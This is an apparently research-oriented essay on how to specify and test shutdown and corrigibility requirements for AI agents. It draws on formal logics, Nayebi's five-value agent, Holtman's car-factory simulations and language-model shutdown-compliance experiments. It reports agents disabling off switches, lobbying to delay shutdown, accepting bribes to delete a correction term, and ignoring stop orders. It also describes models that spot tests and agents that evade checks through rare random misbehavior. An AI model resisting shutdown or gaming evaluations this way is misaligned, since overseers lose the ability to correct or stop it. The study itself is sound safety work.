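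An effect here is a change in a distribution, so the agent in the coin example has no effect on the signal unless the tester also holds the coin fixed. For the result to hold, the tester must also fix every other input that reaches the overseer. An investigator who can't do this has to study a larger system that includes the sources of those inputs. For example, Google might pass a visitor's data to an advertiser, whose response changes the advertisements the visitor sees. An experiment would reveal an effect in Google and its advertisers together, but not necessarily in Google alone. Similarly, an agent might alarm a customer, who then phones the overseer. For shutdown, the larger system seems the right one to study, because the agent has influenced the signal even if the overseer never looks at the agent directly.

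### Which comparison each proposal needs

Most of the proposals need only probabilities or averages, which a tester can estimate by setting the action or the signal and counting what happens:

| Requirement or method | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Forecast invariance | Probabilities of the agent's actions under two forecasts |
| Strict non-influence, baseline requirement | Probabilities of a press after two actions |
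| Utility indifference | Average utility given no press, for each action |
| Causal indifference, obedience to an imposed signal | Averages or probabilities with the signal imposed |
| Control incentives, path-specific objectives | Signals that two actions would produce under the same chance events |

The last row requires more. For example, a path-specific objective pairs an action's results with the signal that the default action would have produced, and nobody can observe both on the same occasion.

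This can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can run its machine in slow mode, the default, or in fast mode. In slow mode, the overseer presses the button on half of all days. In fast mode, the machine overheats on half of all days, and the overseer presses the button on exactly those days. A day with a shutdown is worth 0. Without a shutdown, a day in slow mode is worth 4, and a day in fast mode is worth 12 if the machine stays cool and −20 if it overheats.

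Suppose that the machine overheats in hot weather, which nobody has recorded. If the overseer's presses in slow mode also fall on hot days, the default signal would stop the machine whenever it overheats. Fast mode is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, compared with 2 for slow mode, so the agent chooses fast mode. But if the presses in slow mode fall on cool days, the default signal would stop the machine only when it is working well. Fast mode is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−20) = −10, and the agent chooses slow mode. Experiments in the two modes would produce the same records in both cases. (This example applies the published definition and is not a published result.)

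### Comparing runs of an agent that samples its actions

For forecast invariance, the random choices to compare are the agent's own. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far, apart from the forecast, and let f and f′ be two forecasts. There are three ways to define "acts the same" before the signal:

- **Fix the seed.** A program usually gets its random numbers from a generator, whose starting value, the seed, determines the whole sequence. If r is that sequence and g is the rule that turns it into an action, the requirement is g(h, f, r) = g(h, f′, r) for all h, f, f′ and r.
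- **Match the distributions.** The requirement is P(a | h, f) = P(a | h, f′) for every action a and all h, f and f′.
- **Ask for a matching run.** The requirement is ∀t ∃t′: t′ has forecast f′, and the agent sees and does the same in t and t′ until the signal. Here t is any run with forecast f, and the condition must hold for all f and f′.

Equality under a shared seed implies equal distributions, and equal distributions imply that every finite partial run has a match. Neither implication holds in reverse.

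Comparing runs with the same seed is convenient because it gives an ordinary 2-safety property, but it can reject harmless agents. Suppose that when the forecast is low, an agent cuts the signal wire if its random number is below 0.1, and when the forecast is high, it cuts the wire if the number is above 0.9. The agent cuts the wire 10% of the time in both cases, but it fails the same-seed comparison. An agent can also fail because it draws one extra random number in one run, which shifts every later draw.

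The matching-run requirement is an application of generalized noninterference, a for-all-exists property designed for systems that leave some choices open. As Beutner and Finkbeiner present it, for any two runs there must be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public inputs and outputs of the other:

∀t1 ∀t2 ∃t3: secret(t3) = secret(t1) and public(t3) = public(t2).

In their example, a program reads a secret number and a public number. If the secret number is larger, the program outputs the public number plus an arbitrary natural number. Otherwise, it picks an arbitrary natural number and outputs the larger of that number and the public number. Two runs with the same public number can have different outputs, so the program fails the two-run definition. But whatever the secret number is, the program can output any number from the public number upward, so it satisfies generalized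 noninterference.

That protection weakens once the arbitrary choices have probabilities. Suppose the program tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and uses the number of heads as its natural number. If the public number is 2, the program outputs 2 with probability 1/2 when the secret is larger, and with probability 7/8 otherwise. Someone who sees many outputs for the same secret can therefore work out whether the secret is larger.

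An agent could exploit the same weakness. Suppose it cuts the wire 1% of the time when the forecast is 10%, and 99% of the time when the forecast is 90%. Cutting and not cutting are possible under both forecasts, so the agent passes. Any agent that gives every action some tiny probability also passes. Availability has a similar problem with a random overseer. A persuader that reduces the chance of a signal to one in a million still leaves a signal possible. A developer could instead require that the chance of a signal stay above a stated level.

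Matching distributions seems the best choice for forecast invariance, because it allows changes in how the agent uses its random numbers but not in how often it acts. Clarkson and Schneider show that such requirements can still be hyperproperties if each state records the probabilities of the next states. Two runs may no longer be enough to show a violation, because the tester needs enough partial runs to determine the probability of some behavior. If the system has infinitely many states, this may take infinitely many runs.

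### Forecast invariance as a logical formula

Researchers have developed logics for stating such requirements about Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process specifies a system's states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A scheduler is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, so an agent's policy is a scheduler.

Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended a logic called HyperPCTL to these models. One of their formulas requires that a system have the same probability of reaching some outcome from any two initial states. Adapting it to the agent's first action gives:

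∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). (init_s ∧ init_s′) ⇒ P(◯ cut_s) = P(◯ cut_s′)

Here σ is a scheduler, s and s′ are states of the system under that scheduler, and ◯ means "in the next state". The initial states differ only in the forecast they give the agent, and the label "cut" marks the states that follow cutting the wire. The formula therefore requires the same probability of cutting under every forecast, and the tester adds a similar equation for each of the other actions. (This adaptation is not a published result.)

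With ∀σ, the formula applies to every agent that could operate in the system, so it is false whenever some scheduler can base its choice on the forecast. To test one particular agent, the tester builds its policy into the model so that no choices remain for σ. With ∃σ in place of ∀σ, the formula is true if and only if a forecast-invariant agent exists. A further clause could require that the same agent finish its task at least 90% of the time.

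For later actions, a fair test compares the probabilities that the agent cuts the wire given that no signal has arrived. The overall probability of "cuts the wire before a signal arrives" also depends on how likely a signal is. Suppose an agent cuts the wire at its second action half the time whatever the forecast, unless a signal has already stopped it. With a 10% chance of an earlier signal, it cuts the wire with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With a 90% chance, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Comparing these numbers directly would fail the agent only because a signal stops it more often in the second case. Dividing each number by the chance of no signal gives 0.5 in both cases. HyperPCTL has no division, but it allows products, so the tester can write the same comparison as 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.05 × 0.9.

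Ábrahám and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula if schedulers may use both randomness and memory. An algorithm exists for schedulers that use neither, but those schedulers can't represent agents that sample their actions. Some goals also require both randomness and memory. In one of their examples, one action leads to a target state and another leaves the state unchanged. To reach the target with probability exactly 1/2, a scheduler must choose at random on the first step and, if the state doesn't change, repeat the same action on every later step. A scheduler without memory that gives the action leading to the target any positive probability eventually reaches it with certainty.

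Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduced another logic, PHL, which no algorithm can check in full generality either. One of their formulas concerns two robots in a warehouse. For a given plan of the first robot, its chance of reaching its goal may vary by at most ε, whatever the second robot does. If the overseer takes the place of the first robot and the agent that of the second, a similar formula expresses approximate non-influence:

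∀σ1. ∀σ2. P(◇ press_σ1) − P(◇ press_σ2) ≤ ε

The symbol ◇ means "at some point". PHL also uses self-composition, but its copies make their random moves independently. The copies share only their initial state, so a tester who wants them to share a coin flip has to record the result in that state and forbid the agent from using it.

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker can handle many simpler comparisons of this kind efficiently. It can calculate each probability on the original system, without building a second copy. For approximate non-influence, it needs only the highest and lowest chances of a press that any scheduler can achieve. In the example with two machines, the gap between these two chances is 0 if the agent chooses before the coin toss and 1 if it chooses afterward.

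### Small differences that add up

A small change in conditions can make two equal probabilities unequal. Gerlach and colleagues analyze John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin, in which you toss the coin twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. This makes heads and tails equally likely if the coin's bias never changes. If the chance of heads can drift between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, the probabilities of the two outcomes may differ, but by no more than 0.1.

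An approximate version of forecast invariance limits the largest difference in action probabilities:

|P(a | h, f) − P(a | h, f′)| ≤ ε for all a, h, f and f′.

For example, suppose an agent chooses among three actions at each step:

| Action | Forecast 10% | Forecast 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Write a report | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Cut the wire | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

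The agent meets the requirement for ε = 0.02. But if it faces this choice 100 times before any signal arrives, the chance that it has cut the wire is 0 under the low forecast and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, under the high one. The difference grows because cutting the wire is permanent. If the agent were instead choosing a delivery route independently each day, a one-point difference in how often it took the highway would still be one point on the hundredth day.

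Small differences can also add up across actions. Suppose an agent has 50 ways of working and 50 ways of disabling the button. Under the low forecast, it chooses each way of working with probability 0.02. Under the high forecast, it chooses each of the 100 actions with probability 0.01. Each probability changes by only 0.01, but the chance of disabling the button rises from 0 to 50% in one step. A better measure is d, the largest difference in probability for any set of actions, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences for individual actions.

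If the agent's choices can differ by at most d at any step, the probability of any event during the first n steps before a signal can differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^n. This bound comes from having the two copies share their random draws so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − d. If the rest of the system responds the same way to both, they still agree after n steps with probability at least (1 − d)^n. To keep the difference below 5% over 1,000 steps, d has to be at most about 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

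A developer can limit ratios instead. Dimitrova and colleagues express a requirement of this kind in PHL, differential privacy, under which a database gives similar answers when one entry changes. The corresponding rule for an agent is

P(a | h, f) ≤ k × P(a | h, f′) for all a, h, f and f′,

where k is slightly above 1. With k = 1.02, the rule allows a probability to rise from 0.50 to 0.51 but not from 0 to 0.01. Over 100 steps, the factor can grow to 1.02^100, or about 7. However, an agent that never cuts the wire when it is certain that no signal will come can't cut it under any other forecast either.

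## Checking the requirements by proof and by paired tests

A developer who has a model of a system's rules may be able to prove something about every possible run. If they can only run the system and watch it, they may find violations, but they learn much less about runs that nobody has seen.

### The cost of checking two copies

For a finite model, a checker can list every state the system can reach and look for a violation. Two copies of a system with n states have up to n² pairs of states. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so two copies have about a trillion pairs.

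The checker often reaches far fewer pairs than that. In the test for forecast invariance, the copies start alike except for the forecast, and they stay alike until a signal arrives if the agent meets the requirement. If chance events are also the same in both copies, the checker reaches only about n pairs before the signal for each pair of forecasts.

When a system has too many states to list, the checker looks for an inductive invariant, a fact about the two copies that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. For forecast invariance, it could be "the two copies have seen and done the same things so far". Finding such an invariant proves the requirement for runs of any length.

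As with the program that inserts a secret number into an array, the invariant is easier to find if one copy sometimes waits for the other. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (Itzhaky, Shoham and Vizel, 2023) discusses a program that sums the squares of the whole numbers in a range. Suppose one copy covers 1 to 5, the other covers 3 to 4, and we want to prove that the larger range gives the larger total. If the copies move in lock-step, the first has a total of 1 after one step and the second has 9, so the proof has to track how the first catches up. If the second copy waits until the first reaches 3, the first is already ahead and stays ahead.

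Shemer and colleagues automate the choice of schedule. The user supplies a list of simple facts, such as "the two counters are equal", and the algorithm looks for a schedule and an invariant that it can express with them. It starts in lock-step and rules out scheduling choices that lead to a failed proof. With p facts, trying every schedule could take around 2^(2^p) steps, or about 10^77 for their program that inserts a number into an array, which uses eight facts. Their algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with p, which is still slow but far faster than trying every schedule. If the algorithm finds no proof, the property may still hold, because the facts on the list may be too weak to prove it.

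The schedule also has to be fair, meaning it cannot leave a copy waiting forever when that copy could finish. A schedule that only advanced the first copy would never reach the end of the doubled program, so every assertion about the end would hold trivially. In a shutdown test, an unfair schedule could stop a copy just before it misbehaved.

### Finding the matching run

To verify availability, the checker must show that certain runs exist. In a small model, it can start from each state in which the overseer has not yet decided and search for one path on which the signal arrives and another on which it does not. For larger systems, the checker needs a rule for constructing these runs.

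Beutner and Finkbeiner find such a rule by treating the problem as a game between a refuter and a verifier. The refuter moves through one copy of the system and tries to produce a run that has no match. The verifier responds to each move by choosing the next state of the other copy. The property holds if the verifier has a strategy that keeps the two runs related as required, whatever the refuter does. The verifier has no winning move if the agent has cut the signal wire and the match must be a run in which the signal arrives.

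The verifier can also lose when a match does exist. Suppose an overseer used to decide each evening whether to send the signal, and under a new procedure decides in the morning but still sends it in the evening. A developer wants to know whether every pattern of signals under the old procedure remains possible under the new one. It does, but the verifier has to fix the morning decision before seeing what the refuter's overseer will do that evening. Beutner and Finkbeiner solve problems of this kind by letting the verifier control the schedule too. The verifier lets the refuter's copy run through to the evening and only then starts its own. (The overseer example adapts one of theirs and is not a published result.)

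A winning strategy proves the property, but failing to find one does not disprove it. Itzhaky and colleagues later found a way to search for the matching run, the schedule and the invariant together. They call a pair of states "doomed" if every valid schedule leads from it to a violation, and the property holds if no starting pair is doomed. Their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. For properties that require a matching run, their exact method assumes a fixed limit on the number of next states the system can have at each step.

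### Five values in order of priority

A developer could also design an agent so that a proof of good behavior comes with it. This is the aim of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, which appeared in 2025 and in a workshop version in 2026. In each round of Nayebi's model, the agent can act without asking, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. A human who receives a proposal either allows it or switches the agent off. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority:

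1. **Deference:** 1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing in that round.
3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be met, again compared with doing nothing.
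5. **The task:** ordinary usefulness, which lies between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α1 to α5 by enough that a lower term can't outweigh a higher one. For example, an agent that doesn't wait loses 2α1. Nayebi requires this loss to exceed 2α3 + α4 + 2Bα5, the most the agent could gain from the truthfulness, caution and task terms together. Similarly, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the smallest caution penalty is 0.1, caution needs more than 200 times the weight of the task.

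Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round and shows that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, tells the truth and keeps the caution penalty at zero. Within those limits, the policy does as well as possible on the task. The result holds regardless of what the human knows or how rational they are, but it assumes that the agent maximizes exactly this sum and that the developers can calculate every term.

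Much of the guarantee comes from the first term, which directly rewards the agent for asking permission. The human therefore has to approve every action, which would be slow for an agent that takes thousands of steps. The agent could also persuade the human with statements that are true but misleading. Nayebi relies on the caution term to block such statements when they lead toward something irreversible, so developers have to choose that term's goals well.

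The second term penalizes improvements to the switch as well as damage. An agent that repaired a broken switch would raise the switch's chance of working from 0 to 1 and receive the full penalty. Nayebi intends the term to preserve access to the switch rather than maximize it. But under Soares and colleagues' informal definition of corrigibility, an agent should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.

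Another theorem extends the result to many rounds, subagents that inherit the same values, and terms that the agent has learned imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. However, the conditions in the workshop version exclude nearly all patient agents. Let γ be the discount factor per round. The theorem requires three safety margins, each larger than

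2γ/(1 − γ) × (α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5).

The third margin is smaller than α4, while the sum in brackets is larger than 4α4. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. The limit on the probability of failure also includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so even tiny errors in learning or planning can make the limit useless. This follows from the stated conditions and is not a published result. An agent that plans a long project would need a much larger γ.

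### Agents that no general checker can certify

An attacker might replace the five values with something else. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can examine every possible agent and environment and always decide correctly whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof reduces the question to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A standard reduction of this kind works as follows:

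1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that behaves well while it simulates P, one step at a time.
3. Have the agent disable its off switch if P ever stops.
4. Ask the checker whether this agent ever misbehaves.

A correct answer would also reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The result applies to a checker that must handle all agents over unlimited time. A developer may still be able to verify a particular agent, and a checker can handle a finite model by listing all its states. But a developer who wants a guarantee for every agent an attacker might produce has to restrict the kinds of agent, limit the time or accept less than certainty.

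Nayebi sets a time limit of H steps, where H may grow at most polynomially with the length of the agent's and environment's description and with certain privacy parameters. Nayebi claims that a randomized algorithm can then efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is zero. An auditor could confirm the answer without seeing the model's weights or users' data.

This claim seems too strong without a further assumption. Suppose an agent tosses 1,000 coins and disables its off switch only if the results solve a logical puzzle that has a single solution. Its chance of misbehaving is 1 in 2^1000, which is too small for any feasible number of trial runs to reveal. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the solution by other means. Testing with sampled runs therefore requires assuming that unsafe agents misbehave with at least some minimum probability.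 If that minimum is 1% per run, 299 runs will expose an unsafe agent with at least 95% probability. They would still miss an agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave.

### What a tester can learn from runs alone

A tester who can only run a system can refute some requirements and confirm others, but seldom both:

| Requirement | Can runs show that it fails? | Can runs show that it holds? |
|---|---|---|
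| Halt at the next action | Yes, with one run | No |
| Same actions under two forecasts, for a deterministic agent | Yes, with one pair | No |
| Same probabilities under two forecasts | Only with some confidence, from many runs | No |
| Availability at one saved point | No | Yes, with two runs |
| Availability at every point | No | Not if there are too many points to try |

For the fourth row, the tester saves the system's state and restarts from it until they have seen one run with a signal and one without. If the signal never arrives, the test is inconclusive. For the second row, a single pair of runs is decisive only if everything except the forecast was the same.

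A clean test record also covers only situations like those in the test. Thorstad describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramar about agents whose training data do not fully determine their goals. The argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behavior in training, and concludes that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. The assumption is doubtful, since a training method may favor some reward functions over others. But even without that assumption, agents with identical training records can behave differently in new situations.

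### Simulations of corrected agents

Holtman tested the correction term by running the same simulated car factory with and without it. He also varied the agent's lobbying power, the number of time steps by which one lobbying action could advance or delay the button press that ends petrol production. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after step 6 of 25.

Without the correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press at every level of power above zero. At levels of 1.5 and above, the public never pressed the button within the 25 steps. Holtman tested the corrected agent at five levels from 0.2 to 5, and it behaved identically at all of them. It built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric cars after the public pressed the button.

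The agent in these simulations predicts its world perfectly and always finds the best plan. They therefore show what the corrected reward favors in this small world, not whether a trained system would learn to follow it. They also show the correction failing in two ways:

- **A reason to touch the button.** Holtman let the agent press or disable the button itself, with a small effect on production in that step. If this reduced production by 1%, the agent left the button alone. With no effect, it was indifferent. If it raised production by 1%, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it.
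- **A bribe to remove the correction.** The agent refused an offer of four petrol cars in return for deleting its correction term, but accepted six. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, which equals the reward for 5,000 petrol cars. The agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

The penalty increased the reward needed to get the agent to give up the correction, but a large enough reward would still work. Holtman warns that a very high penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely accidents, or give in to threats that are barely credible.

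An agent trained to be neutral between shorter and longer runs, like the grid-world agents of Cullen and colleagues, needs a different kind of test. Neutrality is a property of the agent's probabilities, so a tester needs many runs to measure it. Distinguishing an agent that chooses the longer run 50% of the time from one that chooses it 60% of the time takes about 200 runs for reasonable confidence. The tester also has to attach a penalty to one of the choices, to check that the agent would not accept the penalty to change the length of its run.

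### Pairs of prompts for a language model

Testing a language model for forecast invariance requires two conversations that differ only in whether the model expects to be shut down or replaced. The recorded sessions that Biyani and colleagues used are a useful starting point because a tester can follow the same history with different messages. In their tests, the message is the shutdown order itself, so they test whether a model obeys an order, not what it does while it only expects one. Schlatter and colleagues warned their models in advance, but compared them with and without an instruction to comply.

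A tester could adapt Biyani and colleagues' method in four steps:

1. Cut a recorded session at a point where plenty of work remains.
2. Add a notice to one copy that the session will end at noon, and to the other a notice of the same length, from the same sender, that it will continue past noon.
3. Let the model work in both copies without sending an order to stop, and compare its actions up to noon.
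4. Repeat this with many sessions and several wordings of each notice.

This design combines their method with the definition of forecast invariance and is not a published protocol. The tester also has to decide in advance which differences matter, because a model that saves its work only when it expects to stop at noon fails the test for the same harmless reason as the robot that puts down its load at 1:55.

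The wording needs care because a shutdown message gives a model more information than the fact that shutdown is coming. Biyani and colleagues tested one message telling the model that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it could process, and should stop immediately. In one case, Kimi K3 treated this order as a reason to hurry, responding that it needed to finish the fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench Verified, this message produced the highest rate of non-compliance of the six they tried.

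Doubts about who sent the message can have a larger effect. When the researchers removed the trusted operator and the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B, but fell from 8.5% to 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures don't isolate the effect of the signature check, because the researchers also dropped the reminder about verification and used one position per task and prompt instead of ten.

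Compliance also varied with when the order came in a session. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply in 21.6% of cases when the order came near the start and 2.9% when it came near the end. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end. A tester who put the two notices at different points in a session could mistake either change for an effect of the forecast.

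### Sampling noise

Sampled responses can differ even when the prompts are identical. Suppose a model fails to stop 1% of the time in both conditions. The two responses will then disagree in about 20 of every 1,000 pairs, even though the condition has no effect. Testers can run pairs with identical prompts to estimate how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

Detecting small effects requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 independent runs in each condition. Repeated runs on one task are not fully independent, because a task that confuses a model once is likely to confuse it again. Biyani and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model on each dataset, but these came from only 50 tasks or sessions, so they resampled whole tasks when calculating their margins of error.

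### Models that recognize a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models. The classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary ones with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Evidence is mixed on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested go with only limited changes in its behavior. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for covert misbehavior in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce the misbehavior, and removing that reasoning could increase it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it has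 noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Paired tests can partly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model is equally suspicious in both conditions, and suspicion changes both rates by the same amount, the difference between the rates stays the same. But a notice about shutdown may itself make the model suspicious. The two conditions would then differ in suspicion as well as in the forecast, and the tester could mistake an effect of suspicion for an effect of the forecast.

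Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognize tests built from real developer conversations than tests built from benchmarks. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the material is.

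The institute's researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two ways. They count how often it mentions being tested without being asked, and they ask it directly to tell test sessions from real ones. A tester could take both measurements for the session that will end at noon and for the one that will continue. If the model is more suspicious in the first, the comparison is unfair. If it is equally suspicious in both, it may be behaving well in both because it suspects a test, and the two sessions would then show no difference even if the model would react to a real shutdown.
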